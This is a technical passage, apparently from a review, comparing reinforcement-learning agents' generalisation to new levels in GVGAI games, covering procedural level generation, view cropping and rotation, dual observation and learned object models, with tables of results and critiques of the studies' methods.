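Another version adds global average pooling (GAP) between these two parts, which reduces the output of each of the 64 filters in the last convolutional layer to a single average. On the 300-by-110-pixel Aliens level described earlier, this reduces 21,760 numbers to 64. Because the number of averages does not depend on the size of the level, the network can run on levels with different screen sizes, which the organisers' baselines could not do in 2018. The winner of the 2019 learning contest at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation also used GAP. The drawback is that averaging discards where objects are on the screen. Each filter covers a window of 36 by 36 pixels, so the network can detect a bomb just above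 the ship, but not which side of the screen they are on.

The third version, PopArt, deals with rewards of very different sizes. A2C's network predicts future reward, which in Seaquest can be a few dozen points or several thousand. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these totals, and trains the network to predict (total − μ) / σ, which has a similar range in every game. Whenever μ and σ change, the program also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. If w and b are that layer's weights and constant, and μ′ and σ′ are the new values, the adjustment is:

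w′ = (σ / σ′) w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

If μ is 100 and σ is 50, a network output of 0.4 means 120 points. If μ then rises to 200 and σ to 100, the adjustment changes the output to −0.8, which still means 120 points.

### Familiar levels and new ones

The table gives the range of win rates across levels for agents trained on two levels. It leaves out level 4 of Missile Command, which every agent wins because it has more cities than missiles.

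| Game and practice levels | Plain A2C, practised | Plain A2C, new | GAP, practised | GAP, new | PopArt, practised | PopArt, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens, 0 and 1 | 97% | 0–22% | 94–96% | 0–26% | 77–80% | 0–25% |
| Missile Command, 0 and 1 | 100% | 0–2% | 98% | 0–2% | 100% | 0% |
| Missile Command, 0 and 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0–7% |
| Zelda, 0 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 0–5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
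| Zelda, 0 and 4 | 72–77% | 0% | 60–70% | 0% | 82–90% | 0% |
| Seaquest, 0 and 1 | 82–88% | 10–70% | 87% | 23–57% | 0–15% | 2–47% |
| Seaquest, 0 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22–79% | 81–100% |

In Aliens, plain A2C won 97% of its plays on each practice level, but only 22%, 0% and 3% on the three new ones. According to Balla and colleagues, the new levels differ only slightly, with the shelters moved or missing. In this variant the player dies on touching a shelter, so a route that was safe on a practice level may be fatal on a new one. Changes to the aliens did less harm. Plain A2C trained on level 0 alone won 70% of its plays on level 1, where the aliens are green instead of blue and move slightly faster.

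Balla and colleagues also report an average win rate over all five levels, which understates the drop on new levels because it includes the two practice levels. In Aliens, plain A2C averaged 44% over all five levels but 8% over the three new ones. In Missile Command, it averaged 60% over all five. It won every play on both practice levels and on the new level that nobody can lose, but almost none on the other two new levels.

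Missile Command involves no chance, because the missiles always take the shortest path to the cities. Balla and colleagues conclude that their agents had only memorised a sequence of moves for each practice level. Some of the new levels may have been too hard because they have fast blue missiles, which are missing from levels 0 and 1, but this doesn't explain why the agents trained on levels 0 and 2 won nothing on level 1. Those agents had practised against both red and blue missiles, and level 1 has only red ones. Two of the three versions shot down some missiles there, so they had probably learned a little more than a fixed sequence.

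Agents did better on new levels of Aliens than on new levels of Missile Command, so Balla and colleagues conclude that randomness in a game helps agents generalise. This is doubtful, because the monsters in Zelda move at random but no agent won any play on a new level of that game. Balla and colleagues suggest that too much randomness stops agents from learning at all, but the agents that practised on levels 0 and 4 won most of their plays on those levels.

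The agents that practised on levels 0 and 1 of Zelda failed to learn. Balla and colleagues attribute this to the variety of monsters on level 1, which has three kinds that move in different patterns. However, Justesen and colleagues trained agents with the same algorithm, A2C, and after 60 million steps on levels 0 to 3 these averaged 7.17 out of 8 points on level 1. The training schedule may partly explain the failure. Balla and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the network, by 5% after every 1,000 updates. Each update used 160 frames, so the rate halved about every 2 million frames and was below 0.2% of its starting value by 20 million. They saw no improvement in any game after that point.

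They also conclude that two practice levels are better than one, but the evidence is thin. On levels 2 to 4 of Aliens, the GAP agents won 23% of their plays after practising on level 0 alone, and 13% after practising on levels 0 and 1. The win rates for agents with one practice level are also all multiples of 5%, as they would be for 20 plays, so each probably comes from one trained agent, not three.

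The experiment had no random agent for comparison. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) argues that researchers should always report a random agent's score on the same levels, because without it readers can't tell whether a low score reflects some skill or none. Justesen and colleagues did include a random agent, and their agents trained on a single Zelda level scored below it in five of eight tests on other human-designed levels.

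Keshari also shows that how an agent picks its actions during a test can reverse the result. In a mining game, the same trained networks scored five times as much as a random agent on new levels when they sampled each action from the probabilities they had assigned, but less than the random agent when they always took the most probable action. Balla and colleagues' agents also sampled their actions in this way, so this problem does not explain their low scores.

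### One different level in Seaquest

Seaquest was the exception. The player loses by touching an animal or running out of oxygen, and wins by surviving to the end. Shooting an animal earns 1 point. Bringing four divers to the surface together earns 1,000 points, but bringing up fewer earns nothing.

Agents trained on levels 0 and 1 rarely brought up four divers at once. Plain A2C won only 10% of its plays on level 4, with an average score of 411. When Balla and colleagues replaced level 1 in training with level 3, where divers appear five times as often, plain A2C and GAP won every play on all five levels, three of which were new to them. Plain A2C's average score on level 4 rose to 5,333.

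The most likely reason is that an agent seldom finds the 1,000-point reward by accident on levels 0 and 1, but often does on level 3. Once it has learned to take divers to the surface, it can do the same on levels with fewer divers. Surfacing also refills its oxygen, so the behaviour that earns the most points helps keep the player alive.

However, Balla and colleagues left out some failed training runs. On this pair of levels, one of the three runs failed for plain A2C, and one of the three failed for GAP. If the missing A2C agent won nothing, the average win rate would fall from 100% to 67%, still well above what the agents achieved after practising on levels 0 and 1. They also left out one GAP run and one PopArt run in Zelda, on levels 0 and 4.

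A learning-track entrant who understood Seaquest could have written a practice level full of divers, but much of the agent's skill would then have come from the entrant's knowledge of the game.

### High scores without wins

The agents with the highest scores often did not win the most. PopArt and plain A2C had both trained on level 0 of Aliens, where PopArt averaged 62 points and won 77% of its plays, while plain A2C averaged 54 points and won 97%. After training on levels 0 and 1 of Seaquest, PopArt scored 1,561 on level 2 and won 47% of its plays, while plain A2C scored 348 and won 70%.

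All these agents trained with the change in score as their reward, and winning or losing Seaquest does not change the score. Balla and colleagues suggest that the way PopArt adjusts rewards may make an agent give more weight to gaining points than to a small penalty or the end of the game. In Seaquest, an agent that rescues four divers and then drowns scores more than ten times as much as one that survives with 80 points.

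Training an agent on the score can discourage it from winning, as an invented example based on Aliens shows. Suppose one alien is left and the agent can shoot it immediately, which earns 2 points and wins the game. The agent could first shoot ten blocks of shelter for 10 points, but it would then have a 30% chance of dying before it shot the alien. Dying costs 1 point. The expected gain from shooting the blocks first is 10 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 11.1 points, so an agent that maximises its score does this and wins only 70% of the time.

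A researcher could add a bonus, B, for winning to the reward. Shooting the alien at once would then be worth 2 + B and waiting 11.1 + 0.7B, so the agent should stop waiting once B exceeds about 30 points. The right size depends on the game, because a bonus that works in Aliens would hardly matter beside Seaquest's 1,000-point rewards.

An agent can also win with a poor score. On the Missile Command level that nobody can lose, some agents won every play with a score of −7.

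### A new level for every episode

If agents memorise the levels they practise on, one solution is never to show them the same level twice. Justesen and colleagues wrote a level generator for each of four games. Each one follows fixed steps but makes some choices at random:

- For Zelda, the generator carves out a maze with Prim's algorithm, which starts from solid wall and keeps opening neighbouring cells until all of them are connected. It then removes some walls, puts the player in a random place, and adds the key, the door and the monsters far away.
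- For Frogs, it puts the player in the lowest row and the exit in the top row. It turns each row in between into road, water or forest, then adds cars to the roads and logs to the water.
- In Solarfox the player never stops moving, and must collect all the gems without hitting a bullet or the edge of the map. The generator places gems in one half or quarter of the map and repeats the pattern in the rest.
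- For Boulder Dash, it makes a cave with a cellular automaton, a procedure that repeatedly updates each cell according to its neighbours. It then adds the player, a door, enemies and at least ten gems in random places.

A difficulty setting between 0 and 1 controls each generator. Higher settings add enemies or items to collect and make the layout more complicated. In Frogs and Boulder Dash they also make the map larger. The generators can produce roughly 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty, so an agent will almost never see the same hard level twice.

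The researchers trained some agents at a fixed difficulty and others with a method they call Progressive PCG (procedural content generation), which starts training at difficulty 0. Each win raises the difficulty of later levels by 0.01, and each loss lowers it by 0.01. A2C's 12 workers share one difficulty setting, so a win or loss by any of them changes it for all. To reach difficulty 1, the agent needs 100 more wins than losses.

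If an agent wins with probability p, the difficulty changes by an average of 0.01p − 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01(2p − 1) per episode. This is positive only if the agent wins more than half its plays. The difficulty therefore tends to settle where the agent wins about half the time, and it can stay there if the agent stops improving.

### Results on generated and human-designed levels

Justesen and colleagues tested the agents on 30 generated levels at difficulty 1 and on the five human-designed levels that come with each game. The table compares progressive training with training at a fixed difficulty of 1. Training lasted 100 million steps for Zelda, 60 million for Boulder Dash and 40 million for the other two games. The scores for human-designed levels are averages over all five.

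| Game and test levels | Fixed difficulty | Progressive | Random agent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda, generated | 4.38 | 4.51 | 0.22 | 6.87 |
| Zelda, human-designed | 1.39 | 2.41 | 0.09 | 8.40 |
| Solarfox, generated | 32.43 | 21.40 | −4.55 | 51.83 |
| Solarfox, human-designed | 28.39 | 17.30 | −2.51 | 46.00 |
| Frogs, generated | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 1 |
| Frogs, human-designed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
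| Boulder Dash, generated | 8.32 | 4.86 | 3.71 | 29.80 |
| Boulder Dash, human-designed | 6.97 | 1.77 | 2.05 | 50.00 |

Progressive training helped most in Frogs, where the score is the share of plays won. Agents trained this way won 57% of their plays on the hard test levels, while agents trained only at full difficulty won none. Easy Frogs levels are small, so even an agent that moves at random can reach the exit, learn from it, and build on what it learned when the map grows.

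The same method failed in Boulder Dash because the difficulty never rose above 0.2. The agents died as soon as the levels contained many enemies and falling rocks, and each death made the next levels easier, so they never practised on hard levels. On three of the five human-designed levels, they scored less than the random agent. Training at a fixed difficulty worked better, though the agents still could not plan far ahead.

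In Solarfox, too, progressive training never reached the hardest levels. Agents trained this way stayed near the middle of the map, probably because the gems are close to the player on easy levels. Agents trained at full difficulty learned to collect gems and dodge bullets, and they scored about 62% of the maximum on both the generated and the human-designed levels. This is the best evidence in the study that generated levels can prepare an agent for human-designed ones, but it comes from a single training run.

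The Zelda agents scored about two thirds of the maximum on generated levels but less than a third on human-designed ones. They had learned to avoid and kill monsters, but only sometimes fetched the key and left through the door.

Other Zelda agents trained only on human-designed levels 0 to 3. They averaged 1.91 on the unseen level 4, compared with 0.88 for the progressive agents and 0.18 for the random agent. Training on four human-designed levels therefore prepared agents better for a fifth than training on a practically endless supply of generated ones. Neither trained group came close to the maximum score of 8.

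### Overfitting to a generator

An agent overfits when it learns features of its training material that do not hold elsewhere. The Frogs result shows that agents can overfit to a level generator as well as to individual levels. The agents won 57% of their plays on hard generated maps they had never seen, so they had not just memorised particular maps. But they won no plays on any of the five human-designed levels.

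Justesen and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the levels. They generated 1,000 hard levels for each game and plotted them with the human-designed levels on a two-dimensional map, where similar levels lie close together. In Boulder Dash, all the human-designed levels were far from the generated ones, which fits the agents' poor scores. In Frogs, level 4 has a river in the player's starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four human-designed levels lay close to a group of generated ones, yet the agents failed on these too, and the researchers could not explain why. The map may miss important differences because it describes each level with only two numbers.

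A more direct test is to train agents on one generator and test them on another. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. They used four generators, which made open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of irregular passages, and layouts built from tiles. The maze generator used Prim's algorithm and then removed some walls, as the Zelda generator does. The table gives success rates on 1,000 maps from each generator, averaged over three training runs.

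| Training maps | Open spaces | Mazes | Passages | Tiled layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open spaces | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| Tiled layouts | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

The robots trained in open spaces drove straight at the goal, which fails when a wall is in the way. In mazes they crashed 96.7% of the time. Robots trained in mazes did much better in open spaces than these robots did in mazes, so the generator an agent trains on matters, as well as the number of maps it sees.

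Training on all four generators produced the best average, 91.5%, with almost no loss on any single one. But the simulation had no fifth generator to test these agents on, so the average does not measure how well they would do on an unfamiliar one. Jestel and colleagues also tested the agents on a real robot. It crossed a room cluttered with objects it had never encountered in training, but in a maze-like room it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal.

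Agents do not always overfit to the generator that made their training levels. *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) describes an agent that trained only on Sokoban levels with four boxes. It solved 73% to 94% of levels from a different generator, which had between one and nine boxes. Its solutions for four boxes took about 100 moves, compared with the generator's 22. Transfer may have been easier because all the levels measured 10 by 10 cells and the rules of Sokoban leave less room for variation than those of Frogs.

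*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on random two-dimensional physics puzzles, in which the agent controls motors and thrusters and must make two shapes touch. The agents were then tested on 74 levels made by hand. The generator could in principle have made all of these levels, unlike the Frogs generator, which could never have made level 4. After 5 billion steps, agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, but made slow progress on the large ones. Because the generator is so broad, many of its levels are trivial or impossible, and the researchers suspect that impossible ones become more common as levels grow.

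### More levels, or better-chosen ones?

Agents usually play new levels better after training on more levels from the same generator. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on between 100 and 50,000 generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 others. Agents rewarded for finishing levels won 9% of the test levels after training on 100 levels, and 65% after training on 50,000. With an extra reward for collecting items, the win rate rose from 20% to 86%. With an extra reward for killing enemies, it peaked at 82% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68% with 50,000. Total training time was the same in every case, so agents trained on more levels had less practice on each.

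These win rates are generous, because Arimura and colleagues counted a level as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts. The experiment is good evidence that more training levels reduce memorisation. However, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so it cannot show whether the agents had overfitted to that generator.

Even a huge number of levels will not help if they all share a misleading feature. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents to find cheese in generated mazes, where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents still found their way through the maze, but to the corner. Ordinary random training avoided this only if about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The Frogs generator has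 a similar regularity, since the exit is always in the top row, although this does no harm as long as the test levels share it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by choosing training levels according to regret, the difference between the best possible result on a level and what the agent achieves there. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret on that level, so the program picks more levels like it. Agents trained this way learned to look for the cheese even when the generator put it outside the corner in only 1% of levels. The method needs some of these levels to start from, or a way to create them by editing others. It also needs an estimate of the best possible result, which was hard to get in a more complicated game with keys and chests.

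The Kinetix experiments used a simpler measure called "learnability", which is p(1 − p) for a level that the agent solves with probability p. It is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. Progressive PCG also tends towards levels that the agent wins half the time, but it uses one difficulty setting for all levels. Learnability is calculated for each level separately, so a program can skip an impossible level without making the others easier.

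A neural network can also design the levels. In *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing* (2020), a generator network and a playing agent trained together on GVGAI's Zelda for 50 million frames. The generator was supposed to make harder levels as the agent improved, to keep the agent's average score down, but it produced only simple, mostly open maps, nearly all without monsters. The paper concludes that the agent never learned to play Zelda in general, because otherwise the generator would have had to make harder levels.

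Researchers now use similar methods to train language models. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) generates problems such as sorting lists and solving Sudoku puzzles, and raises the maximum difficulty by one step when the model solves at least 90% of the hardest ones. Unlike Progressive PCG, it never lowers the maximum. A model trained this way did better on 50 kinds of problem it had not trained on than a model trained at fixed difficulty. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 100 game tasks shown as text, and its play also improved on new versions of those tasks.

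## Does changing what the agent sees help it on new levels?

Changing the agent's view can help it a lot on new levels, but only in some games. In Solarfox, centring the picture on the avatar and cropping it raised the win rate on unseen levels from 49% to 91%. In the WaterPuzzle maze, agents with a related method scored no points on any hidden level.

These methods rely on the area around the avatar often looking similar across levels, even when the levels as a whole look different. If the avatar in Zelda is two cells to the right of a key, it should move left, wherever on the map this happens. But in a screenshot of the whole level, the avatar and key appear at different pixels each time, and the fully connected layer of a standard network has separate weights for each position. The network may therefore have to learn to move left separately for each part of the map, and a few practice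 levels contain too few examples for that.

### Rotating, centring and cropping the picture

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested three changes to the screenshot:

- Translation shifts the picture so that the avatar is always in the centre, and fills the empty space with black.
- Rotation turns the picture so that the avatar always faces up. The program then has to turn the agent's move back. If the avatar faces right in the game and the agent chooses "up", the avatar moves right.
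- Cropping keeps only the area around the avatar, so it always includes translation.

A2C trained on the five human-designed levels of Zelda, Boulder Dash and a modified Solarfox until it stopped improving, which took 200 to 400 million frames. The new levels were 45 other human-designed levels for Zelda, and 50 levels from Justesen's generators for each of the other two games. In a fourth game, Simple Zelda, which had no walls or monsters, the key and door were always to the left of the avatar in training and always to the right in the test. The table gives average win rates for three trained networks, each playing every level 20 times.

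| View | Simple Zelda, new | Zelda, practised | Zelda, new | Solarfox, practised | Solarfox, new | Boulder Dash, practised | Boulder Dash, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 76.7% | 0.4% | 87.7% | 49.0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Rotated | 70.5% | 81.0% | 1.1% | 29.5% | 1.5% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| Centred | 3.8% | 78.7% | 1.0% | 87.0% | 86.1% | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% | 75.0% | 0.9% | 74.0% | 55.1% | 28.3% | 0% |
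| Centred and cropped | 14.9% | 66.7% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| All three | 62.9% | 65.7% | 22.0% | 85.5% | 86.4% | 10.7% | 1.0% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that all three changes are important, but only the Zelda results support this. In Zelda, agents needed both cropping and rotation to win more than about 5% of their plays on new levels. Even 22% is low, though Balla's agents, which had trained on one or two levels, never won on new levels of Zelda. In Solarfox, centring accounted for most of the improvement, and rotation lowered the win rate. Ye and colleagues suggest that an agent in this game mainly needs information about its distance from gems, bullets and the edge of the map.

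Rotation helped most in Simple Zelda, probably because the avatar started each play facing a random direction. A key to the left of the avatar on the map appears on the left of the rotated picture if the avatar faces up, but on the right if it faces down. The agent therefore saw keys on every side during training, even though they were always on the left of the map.

At first even the rotated view did not help. The agents could still tell from small details in the avatar's picture which way was left on the map, and they had learned to go that way. Ye and colleagues replaced the avatar with a plain square, which improved test results in every experiment.

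The agents still failed on new levels of Boulder Dash, but they had hardly learned the practice levels either. Ye and colleagues point out that the player must collect ten diamonds before leaving, and nothing on the screen showed the agent how many it had. Cropping hides distant objects, so it may fail in games where the agent has to act on something far away. Rotation makes sense only if the avatar faces a particular direction.

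### Centring or a smaller view?

Experiments outside GVGAI suggest that centring can help without cropping. The agents in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) always saw the whole grid. To keep it all in view around a centred agent, the researchers enlarged a 7-by-7 grid to 11 by 11. The agents completed 10% to 32% of the extrapolation tests with ordinary coordinates, depending on the test, and 24% to 84% with centred coordinates.

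*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) compared a fixed view of 9 by 9 cells with a 5-by-5 view centred on the agent. The centred view made the training task harder to learn but significantly improved the test results. In control experiments, hiding part of the world did not by itself produce the same improvement. The researchers think the improvement came more from the agent always appearing in the same place in its view.

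A small view may also help because it often hides the edges of the map. *PCGRL+* (2024) studied agents that design levels instead of playing them, and those with smaller views generally did better on map sizes and shapes they had not trained on. The researchers suspect that agents with a wide view used the border to work out their exact position, then rebuilt a map they had memorised. A game-playing agent could likewise use the border to recall a memorised route.

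However, a centred, limited view is not enough by itself. The *Griddly* researchers gave agents this view in games copied from GVGAI and trained them on three levels of each game for 10 million steps. The agents solved only one unseen level, in Labyrinth. Ye's agents trained at least 20 times as long, so some of the *Griddly* agents may just have needed more training.

### Two views at once

Hu and colleagues wanted the benefits of a close-up without losing sight of distant objects. Their method, dual observation, gives the network both a global and a local view of the game. At each tick, the program processes the screenshot as follows:

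1. It makes a global view with the avatar in the centre. If the screenshot is w by h pixels, this view is 2w − 10 by 2h − 10, which is large enough to show the whole level wherever the avatar stands.
2. It makes a local view of the 5 by 5 tiles around the avatar. A tile is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, the size of one grid cell.
3. It identifies each tile. It takes five pixels from the tile's fourth row and five from its fifth column, and averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel. It then compares these ten numbers with those of every tile in a dictionary that the researchers prepared in advance, and picks the entry with the smallest total difference.
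4. It replaces each tile with 16 numbers, one for each possible kind of tile in the game. The number for the tile's own kind is 1 and the rest are 0.
5. It sends the two views through separate convolutional branches. Each branch produces 256 numbers, and the remaining layers combine them to choose an action.

The fourth step is called one-hot encoding. If the program used single numbers, such as 3 for a key, 4 for a monster and 12 for a door, the network would start out treating keys as more like monsters than like doors. One-hot encoding also shortens the input. The Aliens level of 300 by 110 pixels described earlier has 99,000 colour values. Its global view has 59 by 21 tiles, encoded as 19,824 numbers, even though it covers almost four times the area. The local view adds only 400 numbers.

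The dictionary contains tiles from across the GVGAI games, so the agent can recognise a kind of sprite that first appears on a hidden level. It still has to learn what the sprite does. The researchers supplied the dictionary, whereas Dockhorn and Lucas's agent had to find the tiles in the screenshots itself.

The encoding also assumes every sprite fits into one grid cell. Hu and colleagues note that sprites in the 2020 games moved one tile per tick, and that other games might be harder to encode. In Aliens, for example, bombs fall half a cell per tick, so a bomb is often split between two tiles and the program may misidentify each half. Games with gravity and free movement, such as Lunar Lander, would be even harder to encode.

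### Greedy or partly random choices

In tests, a DQN agent usually plays greedily, always taking the action with the highest estimated value. This is why some agents keep walking into a wall on an unfamiliar map, since the picture stays the same and they choose the same action again.

Hu and colleagues therefore also tested DQN with a "scaled softmax", which gives every action some chance. The probability of action a is:

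P(a) = exp(k Q(a)) / Σ exp(k Q(i)), where k = σ / (highest Q − lowest Q)

The sum is over all available actions i. The original formula also subtracts the midpoint of the highest and lowest estimates from each Q, which keeps the numbers small but does not change the probabilities. A higher σ makes the agent greedier. The researchers set σ to 3, so the best-rated action is always e³, or about 20, times as likely as the worst. If four actions have estimates of 10, 8, 4 and 0, the agent chooses them 57%, 31%, 9% and 3% of the time. Estimates of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 give the same probabilities, so the rule works the same way in games with large and small scores.

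The first version of the paper tested this rule on agents that had trained for 200,000 steps. These are DQN's average scores on the hidden levels of GoldDigger:

| Hidden level | Plain screenshot | Global view, greedy | Global view, softmax | Both views, greedy | Both views, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.75 | −2.00 | 123.65 | 36.00 | 126.60 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −1.60 | 29.40 | 54.25 | 69.35 |
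| 4 | −4.75 | 65.20 | 128.65 | 106.85 | 119.40 |

The softmax was at least as important to Hu and colleagues' results as the local view, to which they give much of the credit. On level 2, the softmax raised the score of the agent with only the global view by more than 125 points, and adding the local view then made almost no difference. The local view helped greedy agents on all three levels, but it clearly helped agents using the softmax only on level 3.

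The final version, with longer training, has a similar result. On one hidden GoldDigger level, DQN averaged −1.2 points with greedy choices and 105.8 with the softmax.

Random choices are riskier in TreasureKeeper, where one step towards a monster can end the game. Across all the inputs the researchers tried, DQN won 65 of 240 plays on that game's hidden levels with greedy choices and 43 with the softmax. An entrant who did not know the game's dangers could not tell in advance which rule would work better.

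### Which parts of the method help?

For the final version, Hu and colleagues trained DQN, A2C and PPO with four kinds of input. Each input was either the global view alone or both views, encoded as pixels or one-hot codes. Each agent trained for one million steps and then played every level 20 times. The sample command in the published code, SUSTechGameAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation*, also uses one million steps.

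The improvement was largest in GoldDigger. On level 4, which joins halves of the two practice levels, PPO averaged 7.2 points with the simplest input and 128.4 with the full method. Both parts of the method seem to have contributed. On all three hidden levels, PPO scored significantly higher with the full method than with the simplest input. The full method did significantly better than each of the two intermediate inputs, which had either both views or one-hot codes, on only one level.

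These agents still hardly ever won. PPO with the full method won none of its 60 plays on GoldDigger's hidden levels, and DQN with the softmax won one. OLETS, the planner, won 41. The learning agents collected many jewels and killed monsters, but winning requires collecting every jewel.

In TreasureKeeper the benefit depended on the algorithm. The table shows wins in 60 plays on the hidden levels.

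| Algorithm | Simplest input | Better of the two intermediate inputs | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, greedy | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| DQN, softmax | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| A2C | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| PPO | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Hu and colleagues write that, in GoldDigger and TreasureKeeper, the full method always scored significantly higher than the other inputs or about the same. But in their own tests, A2C scored significantly lower with the full method than with one of the intermediate inputs on two TreasureKeeper levels. They also appear to have trained each agent only once per game, so the significance tests compare particular trained networks, and a second training run might produce a different order.

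In WaterPuzzle, none of the three algorithms scored a point with the full method on any of the three hidden levels, while a random agent averaged 2.8, 0.3 and 3.0 points. PPO with one of the intermediate inputs won level 2 in 7 of 20 plays. No learning agent won either of the other hidden levels, though the random agent won level 4 twice.

The first version of the paper attributes the failure to DQN, which may repeat a familiar sequence of moves when a new level looks similar. This cannot be the whole explanation, since A2C and PPO failed with the same input. A more likely cause is that the basic assumption does not hold in mazes, where two junctions can look identical within a 5-by-5 view but require opposite turns because the key is in a different place.

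### Random starting positions

Hu and colleagues also trained PPO on practice levels that were unchanged except that the avatar started in a new place each time, which should prevent an agent from memorising a single route. With the full method, the agent won both WaterPuzzle practice levels in all 20 plays but scored nothing on the hidden levels. It had probably only learned its way around those two mazes from many starting points.

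Random starts did not help much overall. Across four inputs and nine hidden levels, they significantly raised PPO's score in two cases and lowered it in five. The most encouraging result was in TreasureKeeper, where wins with the full method rose from 4 to 13 out of 60 plays, although the scores on each level did not differ significantly.

In an experiment in the first version, the researchers added new practice levels, which they made by mirroring and mixing the originals or by using maze generators. The new levels brought no obvious benefit either, but the agents had only about 20,000 steps for each of ten levels, which in GoldDigger could be as few as ten full-length plays per level.

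The comparison with Ye's agent has a similar weakness. That agent won none of its plays on the hidden levels of GoldDigger and TreasureKeeper, but Hu and colleagues trained it for far less time than Ye and colleagues had. With dual observation, an agent may therefore learn faster without necessarily generalising better after long training.

### Arcane on the 2021 games

The 2021 baseline agent, Arcane, was PPO with dual observation, which had the best overall results on the 2020 games. The table compares how often Arcane, the random agent and OLETS won on the 2021 games.

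| Game | Arcane, practice levels (40 plays) | Arcane, hidden levels (60 plays) | Random, hidden levels (60 plays) | OLETS, hidden levels (60 plays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraveKeeper | 7 | 16 | 7 | 60 |
| TrappedHero | 20 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| GreedyMouse | 0 | 0 | Unreliable | Unreliable |

In TrappedHero, Arcane won all 20 plays on one practice level, where OLETS won 16 of 20, but it never scored a point on the other practice level or on any hidden level. Arcane had apparently learned a solution that worked only on the first level.

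Arcane won on new levels in only one of the three games, BraveKeeper. Of its 16 wins there, 12 came on level 4, where the random agent also won 7 times. On the other two new levels, Arcane won 4 of 40 plays and the random agent won none, so Arcane had learned a little that carried over.

The planners' GreedyMouse figures are almost certainly a copying error. In the preprint, they are identical to the planners' TrappedHero figures, down to the standard deviations and numbers of wins. They also fit TrappedHero's scoring, with a maximum of 15, while Arcane scored up to 40 in GreedyMouse. Hu and colleagues' claim that Arcane outscored OLETS on four GreedyMouse levels relies on these figures, so it should be disregarded. Arcane's own GreedyMouse results, which are not duplicates, averaged 6.0 and 17.1 points on the practice levels and −0.6, −0.8 and 4.7 on the hidden ones.

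## Do agents that work out a game's rules do better?

Agents that learn a game's rules can need far less practice than agents that learn only which actions pay off. In simple mazes, they have won nearly every play on new levels. They have had much more trouble with randomly moving enemies. The most successful agent of this kind, from 2021, was given extensive knowledge of how such games are built before it started learning.

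DQN, A2C and PPO learn what to do in a situation without learning what will happen next. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a forward model from experience, then plans with it as a planning agent would with the real one. A game's rules are the same on all its levels, so a correct model is still correct on a new map, where a memorised route is useless. However, a single wrong prediction can make a plan fail, and long plans depend on many predictions.

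### Predicting how objects behave

In *Object-Model Transfer in the General Video Game Domain*, Braylan and Miikkulainen (2016) trained a separate model for each kind of object in a game. The GVGAI software supplied every object's position and kind. Each model predicts whether an object will move in each of the four directions, whether it will survive the next tick, and whether something new will appear on its tile. The inputs are the object's last move, the things touching it, the direction it faces and the player's action. The model makes each yes-or-no prediction with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

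Because many games have similar objects, a model from one game may be useful in another. In Chase, for example, the avatar moves in four directions unless a wall blocks it. An agent that knows Chase and has seen a few frames of Escape can notice that both avatars respond to the controls in the same way, and expect walls to block Escape's avatar too.

The agent combines old models with one trained from scratch on the new game. The new model gets a weight of 1, and each old model gets a weight of b − a/2, where b is the old model's accuracy on the new game's data and a is the new model's accuracy. If a is 0.8, an old model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.5, while one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.1, so the agent drops it. The agent then retrains the remaining old models on the new game.

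Braylan and Miikkulainen used 30 games to develop the method and another 30 to test it. They trained the old models on 500 frames from each of six games and gave the agent 10 frames of the new game. On a different level of that game, the combined models predicted 92% to 94% of object changes correctly, compared with 90% to 92% for models trained from scratch. These averages include walls, which are trivial to predict because they never move. For the avatar alone, the combined models were 80% to 85% accurate, compared with 74% to 78% for models trained from scratch.

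That is still low for planning. If a model is right about the avatar 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will predict ten moves in a row correctly only about 11% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether better predictions helped an agent explore three levels of Labyrinth. The agent remembered where it had been and chose the action it predicted would lead somewhere new. The table shows how many more states it visited than an agent moving at random, averaged over the three levels.

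| Frames of practice in Labyrinth | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, with transfer | Extra states, from scratch | Extra states, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 87% | 1 | 28 |
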